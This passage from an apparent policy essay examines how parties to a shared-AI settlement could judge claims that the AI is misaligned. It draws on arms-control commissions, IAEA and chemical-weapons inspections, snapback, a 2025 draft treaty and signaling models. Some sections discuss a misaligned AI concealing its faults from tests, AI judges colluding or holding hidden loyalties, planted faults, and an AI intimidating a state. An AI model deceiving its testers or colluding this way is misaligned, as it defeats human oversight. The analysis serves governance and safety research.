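In early October Musk agreed to complete the purchase on the original terms. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick (2022), paused the case so that the deal could close, and in November she dismissed all the claims at both sides' request, as Feeley (2022) reported in *Twitter-Musk Legal Fight Officially Ends as Judge Dismisses Suit*. Delaware Lawyer (2022) thought Musk's case had "seemed doomed all along on the merits", but that even a sliver of doubt might have made it worth hundreds of millions of dollars in legal fees. If a party could save $20 billion by escaping a deal, a 1 per cent chance of escape would be worth $200 million. A high standard of evidence therefore does not deter every weak claim when the possible gain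 is large enough, and a party could gain much more by leaving a settlement than by escaping any merger.

Former Twitter investors also sued Musk in San Francisco, claiming that he had talked about bots to push down the share price and renegotiate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Misled Twitter Investors Before 2022 Buyout, Jury Says*. In March 2026, more than three years after the buyout, the jury found that two of his tweets had misled investors but rejected the claim of a wider scheme to defraud them, as The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026) explains. The jurors heard about two weeks of testimony, including Musk's, and deliberated for four days before reaching a unanimous verdict. His side said it would appeal. A shared-AI settlement could not wait years for a finding on motive, so its standard for acting would have to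 depend mainly on evidence about the AI.

### An AI that leaves too little evidence

A highly capable misaligned AI might hide its faults so well that no alarm about it could meet a useful standard of evidence. Suppose better concealment reduces the share of faults that honest testing catches from 80 per cent to 5 per cent, while testing still wrongly reports a fault in 2 per cent of sound AIs. An alarm would then be only 12 per cent likely to be true, even if no state raised alarms opportunistically. If testing caught only 2 per cent of faults, an alarm would carry no information, because testing would report faults equally often in sound and misaligned AIs.

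Lower thresholds do not solve this problem. At 12 per cent, an alarm seems to justify a joint pause, but a pause is useful only if investigators can find the fault. If they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it, B falls to 4.5 and the threshold for a pause rises to 18 per cent. The objection therefore holds for evidence from tests of the finished system, and it is most serious for the AIs that would do the most harm.

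Other evidence might survive. An AI that hides its goals today may have hidden them badly at an earlier stage of training, and the parties could hold sealed copies from that stage. A sealed copy also can't prepare for a test that somebody invents three years later. The AI may also give itself away by mistake. If it had a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, it would have about a 40 per cent chance within ten years, though in *AI 2027* Consensus-1 needs far less time than that.

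A more drastic rule would require the operators to prove that the AI is aligned. A clean result from a test that catches 5 per cent of faults lowers the chance of misalignment only from 5 to about 4.9 per cent, so no safety case based on such tests could bring it below 2 per cent. The rule would stop a misaligned AI, but it would also stop every sound AI that was equally hard to test, so parties that accepted it should never have handed over power.

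A lack of evidence doesn't prove that the AI is hiding something, though an opportunist could also turn the objection into an argument that it does. A sound AI would leave the same clean record as a misaligned one that hid its aims, so the chance of misalignment would stay at about the 5 per cent that the parties accepted when they signed. A government that finds 5 per cent too high has a good reason not to sign, but it can't present the same figure years later as a new discovery about the AI.

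## Who could judge the claim?

Somebody has to apply the standard of proof, and each party would prefer a judge who is likely to agree with it. Under joint adjudication, a body that all the parties accepted beforehand judges the claim of misalignment. Arms-control treaties have tried this in several ways. Some leave the decision to officials of the parties, who talk until they agree. Others have an international agency investigate and a council of states vote on its findings. Under the Iran deal, a result fixed in advance took effect automatically unless a council voted to prevent it. The designs differ most in what happens when the members can't agree.

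### Commissions of the parties

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with doubts about their first agreements on nuclear arms. An official account, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), describes how it worked. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and some advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The commission had no neutral members and took no votes, so a question stayed open until both governments were satisfied.

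One such question arose in 1973, when the Americans noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, they broke a freeze on new launchers. The Soviet side replied that they were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos. The Americans kept watching, found that their intelligence supported this answer, and closed the matter in 1977. The Soviet Union, in turn, objected to shelters that hid American silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually cut their size by about half. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted, before the Americans could raise it, that it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, and it finished dismantling them within months.

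The commission also clarified vague terms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred each side from testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", without saying what that meant. The two sides agreed a statement on this in November 1978. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* added that a missile passing through certain radars' field of view did not count as tracking, and that later doubts would go to the commission. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) dealt with air-defence radars at test ranges. A similar commission could have defined "according to need" for a shared AI, provided that the country benefiting from the ambiguity was willing to end it.

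Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, credited much of the commission's success to secrecy. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, and he thought this made the exchanges unusually candid. The US government still told several congressional committees about the understandings it reached. Buchheim was defending his own commission to senators who were considering a new treaty, so he had reason to praise it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* had argued a year earlier that the ambiguities in the treaties reflected Soviet interests and that answering complaints with legal argument could be self-defeating. The silo and launcher cases support Buchheim's view, since the Americans could check both outcomes for themselves.

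But a commission made up of the parties works only if they want it to. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. The commission never settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, which met only when one side asked, also worked well at first, according to Anderson and Nelson. The United States first raised the Russian missile privately in 2013 but did not ask the commission to meet until November 2016. Anderson and Nelson suggest that the delay may have led Moscow to think Washington was reluctant to impose consequences.

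A party can also refuse to meet. New START's commission had met 19 times when Russia postponed its November 2022 session, four days before the opening. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that Russia blamed the state of relations between the two countries and then refused to set a new date, although the treaty did not allow this as a reason. In a dispute over a shared AI, a government that liked the AI's decisions could also refuse to meet, and the AI would keep running in the meantime.

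### Inspection agencies

An agency with its own staff can investigate even if the accused state stays away from the meeting. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, report to a board of 35 states. The board can find by majority vote that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check the country's nuclear material. It can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

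In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a little plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's chemical analysis suggested it had done so several times. The following February the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding the waste. The board asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the board found it in breach. The agency had reached a sound judgment within about a year of its first inspections, but it had no way to get into the two sites, and North Korea froze the programme only under the Agreed Framework.

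The agency has also missed a secret weapons programme. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran the programme elsewhere. Inspectors of a shared AI could make the same mistake if they tested only the copy its operators gave them.

A finding can also have effects the agency does not control. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. It had been planning the attack for much longer, so the vote can hardly have caused it, but the timing let Israel present it as a response to a proven danger. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said within days that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. If a technical body found that a shared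 AI had failed a test, a state might likewise cite the finding to justify a restart that it did not support.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has stronger inspection powers on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a search at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. The search goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's council votes within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Yet no member has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of a search that finds nothing, so an easy procedure doesn't guarantee that sincere claimants will use it.

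For years the organisation's inspectors could say whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team with the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017, after it had blamed the Syrian government. In June 2018 the organisation's members bypassed the veto by voting 82 to 24 to give its own staff that power. In April 2020 the organisation's new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the report, but in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

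The members could overcome Russia's objection because there were nearly 200 of them and none had a veto. A settlement between two great powers would have no such majority unless other states joined with real votes. The Ltamenah finding also came three years after the attacks. The parties to a settlement could wait that long to find out who had planted a fault in a shared AI, but they would need to know much sooner whether the fault existed.

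### A reversed default

The Iran deal's negotiators expected deadlock, so they designed a procedure, called snapback, that would work despite it. Under Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to carry it out. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Normally a permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran from new sanctions, but under snapback a permanent member that complained could use its veto to bring the old ones back.

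The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that a state that had left the deal could not use the procedure, and the Council took no action. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but most governments ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in early 2021. Iran was by then openly exceeding the deal's limits, but the dispute was almost entirely about whether the United States had the right to complain.

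Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The reversed default had produced a formal result in 30 days, but Iran and two permanent members of the Council, Russia and China, called it invalid, partly because they thought the Europeans had broken the deal themselves.

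Also, no one had to decide whether the 2025 complaint against Iran was true. That mattered little because Iran's excesses were public, but it would matter a great deal if the complaint were about an AI's goals. Suppose a settlement allowed reactivation 30 days after an alarm unless all the parties voted against it. An opportunist could secure its own exit with a single vote and would only have to wait a month. It would gain much less from that vote if the automatic result were a joint pause. The drafters could also copy the chemical-weapons rule and exclude the claimant from the vote, but in a settlement between two states, the other state would then judge the claim alone.

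| Body | Who sits | What happens if they disagree | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | American and Soviet officials | The question stays open | Settled several disputes, but not Krasnoyarsk |
| INF Special Verification Commission | Officials of the parties | The question stays open | Useful early on, with little result in 2016–17 |
| IAEA | Its own inspectors and a board of 35 states | A majority makes the finding, but a veto can block UN action | Caught North Korea in 1992–93, missed Iraq before 1991 |
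| Chemical-weapons organisation | Its own inspectors and a council of 41 states | A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters object | No challenge inspection yet; named Syria after three years |
| Snapback | The 15 members of the Security Council | Sanctions return | Most states ignored it in 2020; Russia and China rejected it in 2025 |

### An alarm under the 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text on AI that sets out a procedure for disputes. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. The agreement is meant to halt the development of superintelligence, not to govern a shared AI, and building a system like Consensus-1 would violate it.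 Its procedures can still show how a settlement that borrowed them might handle a claim of misalignment.

Suppose China alleges that the shared AI favours the United States. The draft agreement provides for complaints against parties, and the AI is not a party, so China would have to address its complaint to the United States. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, and Scher and colleagues shortened this because AI develops quickly. If China were not satisfied with the answer, it could go to the agreement's Executive Council, which could order a technical body to collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. The draft sets no deadline for this stage.

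China could also ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approved it, the United States would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries would have to accept the inspectors. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so the United States could block the inspection. It could also veto the technical body's decisions.

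This rule makes sense for the danger Scher and colleagues have in mind, a secret project in a third country that alarms both powers equally. But in a dispute between the two powers, it gives a veto to whichever one the AI favours. The accuser has to persuade its rival, however strong the evidence is.

Other parts of the draft resolve disagreements differently. A medium-sized training run needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so it doesn't start if they disagree. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten certain limits at once, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer. A settlement could use a similar power to pause a shared AI for 30 days while the council debated. The drafters would have to exempt the pause from the members' veto, or a member could block it when it was most needed.

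An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids the two-member deadlock by having a council of 15. The five permanent members of the Security Council always sit on it, ten others are elected to two-year terms, and a majority can approve an inspection. China would then need seven other votes to inspect an American site. The United States might still refuse to admit the inspectors after losing such a vote, so Scher and colleagues may have been realistic in giving the two powers a veto.

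The draft also provides for states acting alone. If a party has credible evidence that someone is breaking the rules to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber-attacks to air strikes on computer hardware. These must be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort. The state must publish its reasons and say when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Nobody may use such actions as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The council reviews each action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

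Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions that they deem necessary" for its own security. Likewise, a government convinced that its people were in danger would restart its AI without permission if it could. A settlement can only make waiting seem less dangerous.

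A party that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. This is nearly the opposite of a fallback clause, which would let the departing state restart its machines. An opportunist would gain little by withdrawing on these terms, but a sincere state would spend a year under an AI it feared and then have nothing to replace it with. Scher and colleagues doubt that barriers to withdrawal always work, citing North Korea's exit from the NPT.

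### Evidence that the claimant can't show

All these procedures assume that the claimant can present its evidence. A government may have learned of a fault from an engineer in its rival's laboratory or from a tapped cable, and revealing the source might get the engineer arrested or the cable cut. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. A state that wants to expose a violation may keep quiet to protect its sources, or it may make the charge without the proof, as the United States did in public for years over the Russian missile. An opportunist with no proof would also say that its evidence was secret.

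The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much a sincere claimant could lose if it can't show its evidence. It had 531 sincere alarms, 360 of them true, and 1,000 opportunistic ones, 50 of them true. Suppose that half of the sincere claimants can show their evidence and that no opportunist can forge any. An alarm with evidence is then 68 per cent likely to be true. Of the remaining alarms, about 265 sincere ones and all 1,000 opportunistic ones, only 18 per cent are true. If nobody asked for evidence, any alarm would be judged 27 per cent likely to be true, so asking for it leaves a claimant that has to protect a source worse off.

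A shared AI gives the claimant another reason for secrecy. If the claimant found the fault with a new test, publishing the test would show the AI how to pass it next time. Some sources would also incriminate the claimant. For example, a government that had tested a stolen copy of the AI would have to admit the theft, and its rival would want to discuss that rather than the fault.

One remedy is to show the evidence to a few people in private, as the IAEA did with the satellite photographs in 1993. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the agency after it improved its protection of secrets. But this arrangement also gives influence to the countries with the best spies, which can choose what to hand over. It can also be unfair to the accused. When the agency questioned Iran in 2008 about suspected weapons work, it could not give Iran copies of some of the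 documents because the states that supplied them would not allow it. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it was not allowed to examine.

A trusted intermediary could study the evidence and report only whether it was convincing. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of the secret alarms from sincere claimants and 10 per cent of those from opportunists. About 49 per cent of the alarms it accepts would then be true, compared with 18 per cent of all secret alarms. This improvement depends on the intermediary being hard to fool and on both sides believing that it is. A panel of scientists from states outside the settlement might qualify, if those states did not depend on the shared AI themselves.

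The technical body in the 2025 draft could not do this job. It has to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it also has to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If China gave it evidence from a source inside an American laboratory, the Americans would see it and might identify the source. Scher and colleagues include the sharing rule so that both powers can check compliance for themselves. A settlement that allowed secret alarms would need an exception, perhaps letting the intermediary withhold evidence from the accused side for a fixed period while it checked the claim.

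### AI systems as judges

AI judges could at least save time. One person spending half an hour on each of the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry would have needed about 16 working weeks, but AI agents did most of that work within days. An AI could also run thousands of tests on a sealed copy overnight, so a council with a 30-day deadline might have results within the first week. It could also act as the intermediary, who would read one side's secret evidence and the other side's logs, report a verdict, and then be deleted.

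It would be hard to decide whose AI should judge the claim. The shared AI can't judge itself, and an AI that one country built might have a hidden loyalty to that country. If each country supplied a judge and each judge took its owner's side, they would deadlock as the two-member council would, but within minutes. The judges might also secretly cooperate with each other, as the two national AIs do in *AI 2027*.

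A verdict against the interest of the judge's owner would still be valuable. Suppose the shared AI favours the United States and an American AI examines it. China thinks there is an even chance that the American judge is honest. An honest judge has the same error rates as the honest tests in the earlier example, while a dishonest one clears the shared AI whatever it finds. A reported fault would still raise China's estimate of misalignment from 27 to 94 per cent, because a dishonest judge would never report one. A clean result would lower the estimate only to 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if China were sure that the judge was honest. Likewise, the Americans would find a Chinese judge more convincing if it cleared the AI than if it condemned it.

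The most capable AI judges would also be the most dangerous to use. Under a settlement, each country's best AI apart from the shared one would be the system it had idled. Using that system to judge the case would partially reactivate it, which an opportunist might request for that reason. Older models would be safer but easier to deceive. For now, AI judges would be most useful where people can check their work, for example by finding the 20 log entries out of 20 million that best support the charge. The council would then have to read only those 20, but it would still be relying on the AI not to have left out other important entries.

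## What could a claimant give up to show that it is sincere?

Judges who can't read an AI's goals may still learn something about a claimant's sincerity from what it is willing to give up. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would lose too much by doing it. It is hard to find an act that opportunists would refuse but states with a real fear could still accept.

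### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such a signal is possible. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell which are which before hiring them. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises any worker's wage by 1, so the less productive workers won't study if y* is above 1, and the more productive workers will if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful. If studying cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

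A flat fee for raising an alarm fails this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere claimant gains 50 from reactivating at once, because it escapes an AI that it fears, and an opportunist gains 60, because it expects to win a race. A fee below 50 deters neither, a fee above 60 deters both, and a fee between 50 and 60 deters only the sincere claimant. If the gains were reversed, a fee in that range would deter only the opportunist, but drafters can't count on that, because a state that expects dominance may gain far more by leaving than a frightened state gains in safety.

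Spence's model suits a rare event. He limited it to people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signals, and a state might claim misalignment once in a generation.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to states and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, which their own public will impose later if they don't follow through.

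A claimant could give up its share of the shared AI's computing power for a year before anyone examined its claim. This has the same weakness as a flat fee. Its leader could also promise in public to scrap the national AI if the judges cleared the shared one. A sincere leader risks less by making this promise, because he expects the judges to agree with him. But voters may forgive a leader who breaks it and gains a decisive advantage for the country. The state would make a stronger commitment by giving a neutral custodian the only keys to its reserve of old chips, since that doesn't rely on voters to enforce it.

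Restarting a national AI is also expensive, but it would be weak proof of sincerity because an opportunist wants the running machines and would gladly pay for them. A restart resembles military mobilisation, which Slantchev (2005) analyses in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising troops costs money whether or not war follows, but it also improves a state's chance of winning. Slantchev finds that this makes bluffing possible, contrary to models in which a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands.

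A refundable deposit looks more promising. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. The sender pays instalment costs later whatever happens. It pays reducible costs at the start, but can offset them later by following through. In 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory. He varied the kind of cost the threat carried and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when it was low.

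This is weak support for a deposit. The participants were judging whether a country would carry out a threat, not whether a claim about a machine was true, and a claimant would recover its deposit through a ruling, not through its own conduct. Quek also mentions an earlier experiment of his in which determined players were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal, so a signal that should work in theory may not persuade a suspicious rival.

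### A bond that depends on the ruling

Suppose the claimant has to deposit a bond, which it forfeits if the judges don't uphold its claim. If they uphold 80 per cent of sincere claims and 10 per cent of opportunistic ones, then on a bond of 100 a sincere claimant expects to lose 20 and an opportunist 90. Both deposit the same amount, but the expected cost is lower for the sincere claimant, as Spence's condition requires.

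Let G be what a state gains by reactivating, q the chance that the judges uphold its claim, and b the bond. A state that may restart at once keeps G whatever the ruling, so it raises the alarm if G is greater than its expected loss of the bond, (1 − q)b. The largest bond it would accept is therefore G / (1 − q), which is 50 / 0.2, or 250, for the sincere claimant and 60 / 0.9, or about 67, for the opportunist. Any bond between 67 and 250 deters the opportunist but not the sincere claimant.

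Now suppose the judges are worse and uphold 30 per cent of sincere claims and 20 per cent of opportunistic ones. The sincere claimant would accept a bond of up to 71 and the opportunist one of up to 75. Any bond large enough to deter the opportunist would also deter the sincere claimant, so no bond can show that a claimant is sincere.

If the state instead has to wait for the ruling before it restarts, it gains G only if the judges uphold its claim, so the largest bond it would accept is qG / (1 − q).

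| Share of claims upheld (sincere, opportunist) | Restart | Largest bond the sincere claimant accepts | Largest bond the opportunist accepts | Bonds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10% | At once | 50 / 0.2 = 250 | 60 / 0.9 = 67 | 67 to 250 |
| 30%, 20% | At once | 50 / 0.7 = 71 | 60 / 0.8 = 75 | None |
| 80%, 10% | After the ruling | 40 / 0.2 = 200 | 6 / 0.9 = 6.7 | 6.7 to 200 |
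| 30%, 20% | After the ruling | 15 / 0.7 = 21 | 12 / 0.8 = 15 | 15 to 21 |

Waiting to restart helps because an opportunist then gets its prize only if it deceives the judges. This matters most when the prize is dominance. If the opportunist gained 600 instead of 60 and could restart immediately, the bond would have to exceed 667, far more than the sincere claimant would accept. With a wait, a bond of 67 would be enough.

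Even so, a bond depends on good judges. With the poor judges, the range from 15 to 21 is so narrow that the drafters would need to know each side's gains almost exactly. If the opportunist gained 90 instead of 60, it would accept a bond of up to 22.5, and the range would vanish. A party that had planted a fault in the shared AI would also defeat the scheme, because the judges would probably uphold its claim. If its chance of success were 95 per cent, only a bond above 1,200 would deter it from an immediate restart, and it would usually get the bond back.

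Within the workable range, a smaller bond is usually better. Spence noticed that raising the education requirement above the minimum hurts the productive workers and gives employers no more information. Likewise, a bond of 240 separates the two claimants no better than a bond of 80, and a sincere claimant would forfeit the larger sum one time in five. The drafters would still want some margin, since they would have to guess the opportunist's gain.

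Waiting is risky if the alarm is true. If a misaligned AI has a 5 per cent chance each month of becoming impossible to stop, the chance over a six-month inquiry is about one in four. The delay can also make the bond useless for telling claimants apart. In the example with the poor judges, if waiting reduced the sincere claimant's gain from 50 to 35 and left the opportunist's at 60, both would accept a bond of up to 15, and no bond would deter only the opportunist. A joint pause during the inquiry would remove most of the risk of waiting, provided that it really stopped the AI. The parties could then reasonably make every claimant wait.

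### The choice of remedy

The remedy a claimant asks for is also some evidence of whether it is sincere. A party that fears the shared AI should accept suspending it for everyone, including itself, while an opportunist would insist on having its own AI.

Suppose a joint suspension is worth 45 to a sincere claimant and 5 to an opportunist, who benefits from the weeks without monitoring. The settlement lets the claimant choose between this suspension and an immediate restart with a bond of 100. With the good judges, the restart is worth 50 − 20, or 30, to the sincere claimant and 60 − 90, or −30, to the opportunist, so both choose the suspension. A charge of 6 for the suspension would deter the opportunist and still leave the sincere claimant with a gain of 39. The charge would work whatever the judges later decided, but the bond on the restart would still depend on good judges.

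An offer to accept a modest remedy shows little about a claimant's sincerity if the claimant expects a refusal. The United States, for example, offered to stay in the INF Treaty if Russia scrapped its missile, which would have resolved the American complaint without freeing the United States to build missiles of its own. Russia refused, so the offer was never tested, and a government determined to leave could have made the same offer. In a settlement, a claimant's choice of a suspension should therefore bind the claimant and take effect without the rival's consent.

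An opportunist could pass the test if it would rebuild faster than its rival. If it expected the suspension to collapse and every state to start rebuilding, it could request a suspension and still win the race. An even chance of gaining 60 would be worth 30 to it, far more than a charge of 6. A state whose economy relied less on the shared AI would also find the wait easier. A clean earlier version of the shared AI, which the parties would need anyway in case of a planted fault, would reduce these advantages. If that version also failed, the parties could limit every state to the same old models and the same amount of computing power. Inspectors might be able to enforce the limit on computing power, but they would have trouble detecting a state's secret improvements to its training method.

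A sincere state could also fail the test because it distrusts joint repair. It may believe that its rival planted the fault, or that engineers who missed it once will miss it again. If the systems that designed the shared AI had passed their own faults on to it, as in *AI 2027*, asking them for a repaired version would be a poor remedy. A state in this position would refuse the repair and demand its own AI, as an opportunist would.

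Judges could better distinguish sincere claimants from opportunistic ones by offering more remedies. They might propose repair by engineers from outside the settlement, a longer shutdown for all parties, or equal restarts of old models under inspection. If a state rejects every remedy that would not strengthen it against its rival, the others have good reason to suspect it. The state may still be sincere, because it may want protection from a rival it expects to cheat during a shutdown.

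### Escape clauses in trade treaties

Trade negotiators have faced a similar problem for decades. Their agreements limit tariffs but often include an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily raise a tariff when one of its industries is in trouble. Each government knows how much pressure it is under at home, but its partners can't measure this.

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, modelled two such governments. The clause in their model sets one maximum tariff for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. If using the clause costs nothing, any government that wants a higher tariff will claim that times are exceptional. The lower limit then has no effect, so the clause is worthless. A fallback clause that let a state restart its AI on its word alone would be worthless for the same reason.

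Bagwell and Staiger tried three ways of making a government give something up when it invokes the clause. One is to hold the government to the higher tariff, even if it would have preferred something in between. This hurts governments under mild pressure more than those in real trouble. A settlement could likewise require a state that restarted its own AI to disconnect completely from the shared one for five years. A state that fears the shared AI would want to disconnect anyway, while an opportunist would probably want to use both.

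The second way is a payment to the trading partner that rises with the pressure the government claims to be under. In the model, governments that care enough about the future can reach fully efficient tariffs this way. A settlement could use the same sliding scale and charge more for a restart than for a pause. But a rival that collected every forfeited bond would have a reason to get true alarms rejected, so spending the money on independent tests of the AI would do less harm.

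The third way is a limit on repeated use. A government that invokes the clause in one period can't invoke it in the next, so if it uses a weak excuse now, it can't use the clause when it has a better reason in the next period. The WTO has a similar rule. After a government protects an industry under its safeguard rules, it must wait as long as the protection lasted before doing so again. Bagwell and Staiger show that a limit like this can leave both governments better off, at least if they are patient and all levels of pressure within the range are equally likely. In a settlement, it would discourage a state from asking for one pause after another, but it wouldn't deter a state that needed to leave only once. It could also block a second claim that was true, so the drafters might lift the limit when another party supports the claim.

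Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, focus on how much a government must give up to use an escape clause. If it is too little, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too much, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement altogether. They cite records from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that came before the WTO. Governments invoked its main escape clause, which entitled the affected exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They have invoked the rules against dumping (selling exports below a fair price), which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times since 1970.

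An opportunistic state would also look for whichever way out of the settlement required the smallest sacrifice. If the drafters required a large sacrifice for alleging misalignment, a state might instead accuse its rival of hiding chips, even if it had no more evidence for that. Every claim that leads to a restart would therefore have to require a similar sacrifice.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government imposes the penalty on itself, and the institution only checks that it has done so and tells the others. The government accepts the penalty because it wants to return to the agreement with its reputation intact. This arrangement suits a joint pause, after which everybody goes back to the shared AI, but not a restart by a state that expects to win a race, since that state would have little use for its reputation afterwards. Rosendorff and Milner note that the ABM and INF treaties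 allowed withdrawal but no temporary escape, and suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden pressures at home over arms than over trade. Another possible reason is that a temporary escape from an arms treaty can produce a lasting advantage.

A tariff helps a government's own industry at its trading partners' expense, while a true warning that the shared AI is misaligned helps everyone who lives under it. A sacrifice that would be sensible to require for a tariff may therefore be much too large to require for a warning.

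### Penalties and honest warnings

The main objection to bonds is that they deter sincere claimants who have weak evidence. If a sincere state can restart at once but has to risk a bond of 100, it will make a claim only if it thinks the chance of the claim being upheld is above 50 per cent. With a bond of 67, the threshold is about 25 per cent. If the state has to wait for the ruling before restarting, even a bond of 7 deters it when the chance is below about 12 per cent. Yet in the earlier example a joint pause was worthwhile at little more than a 1 per cent chance of misalignment, so bonds would prevent many warnings that the other parties would want to hear.

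Suppose a bond deterred nine in ten of the opportunists in the earlier example and half of the sincere claimants. The chance that an alarm is true would rise from 27 to about 51 per cent, but the number of misaligned AIs that sincere claimants correctly report would fall from 360 to 180.

Fear of retaliation can silence claimants even without a bond. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model an authority that relies on a monitor to report a misbehaving agent, who can threaten to punish the monitor if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes exactly when it receives a report, the intervention shows the agent that the monitor has talked, so the agent can make punishment depend on reporting. An authority that responds too readily may therefore receive no reports. In a settlement, a great power that benefits from the shared AI might threaten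 a small state, or the AI itself might do so if it controls the state's electricity. A long silence from that state would therefore be poor evidence that the AI was sound.

In an earlier version of the work, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) concluded that a successful policy must garble the reports, so that the authority sometimes intervenes without a report and sometimes holds back when it has one. Suppose a council receives a confidential warning about the shared AI in 5 per cent of months. It runs a surprise test in 80 per cent of those months and in 20 per cent of the others. Only about 17 per cent of the tests follow a warning, so a test reveals little about whether anybody has complained.

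They also advise the authority to get monitors to complain first and then scale up enforcement, without changing how much each intervention reveals. The council could begin with tests in 20 per cent of the months with a warning and 5 per cent of the others. The share of tests that follow a warning would still be 17 per cent, and the council could raise both rates once states had begun to use the channel. However, it would run needless tests and sometimes leave a true warning untested for another month. The method also can't protect a state that openly restarts its own AI, because everybody can see who did it.

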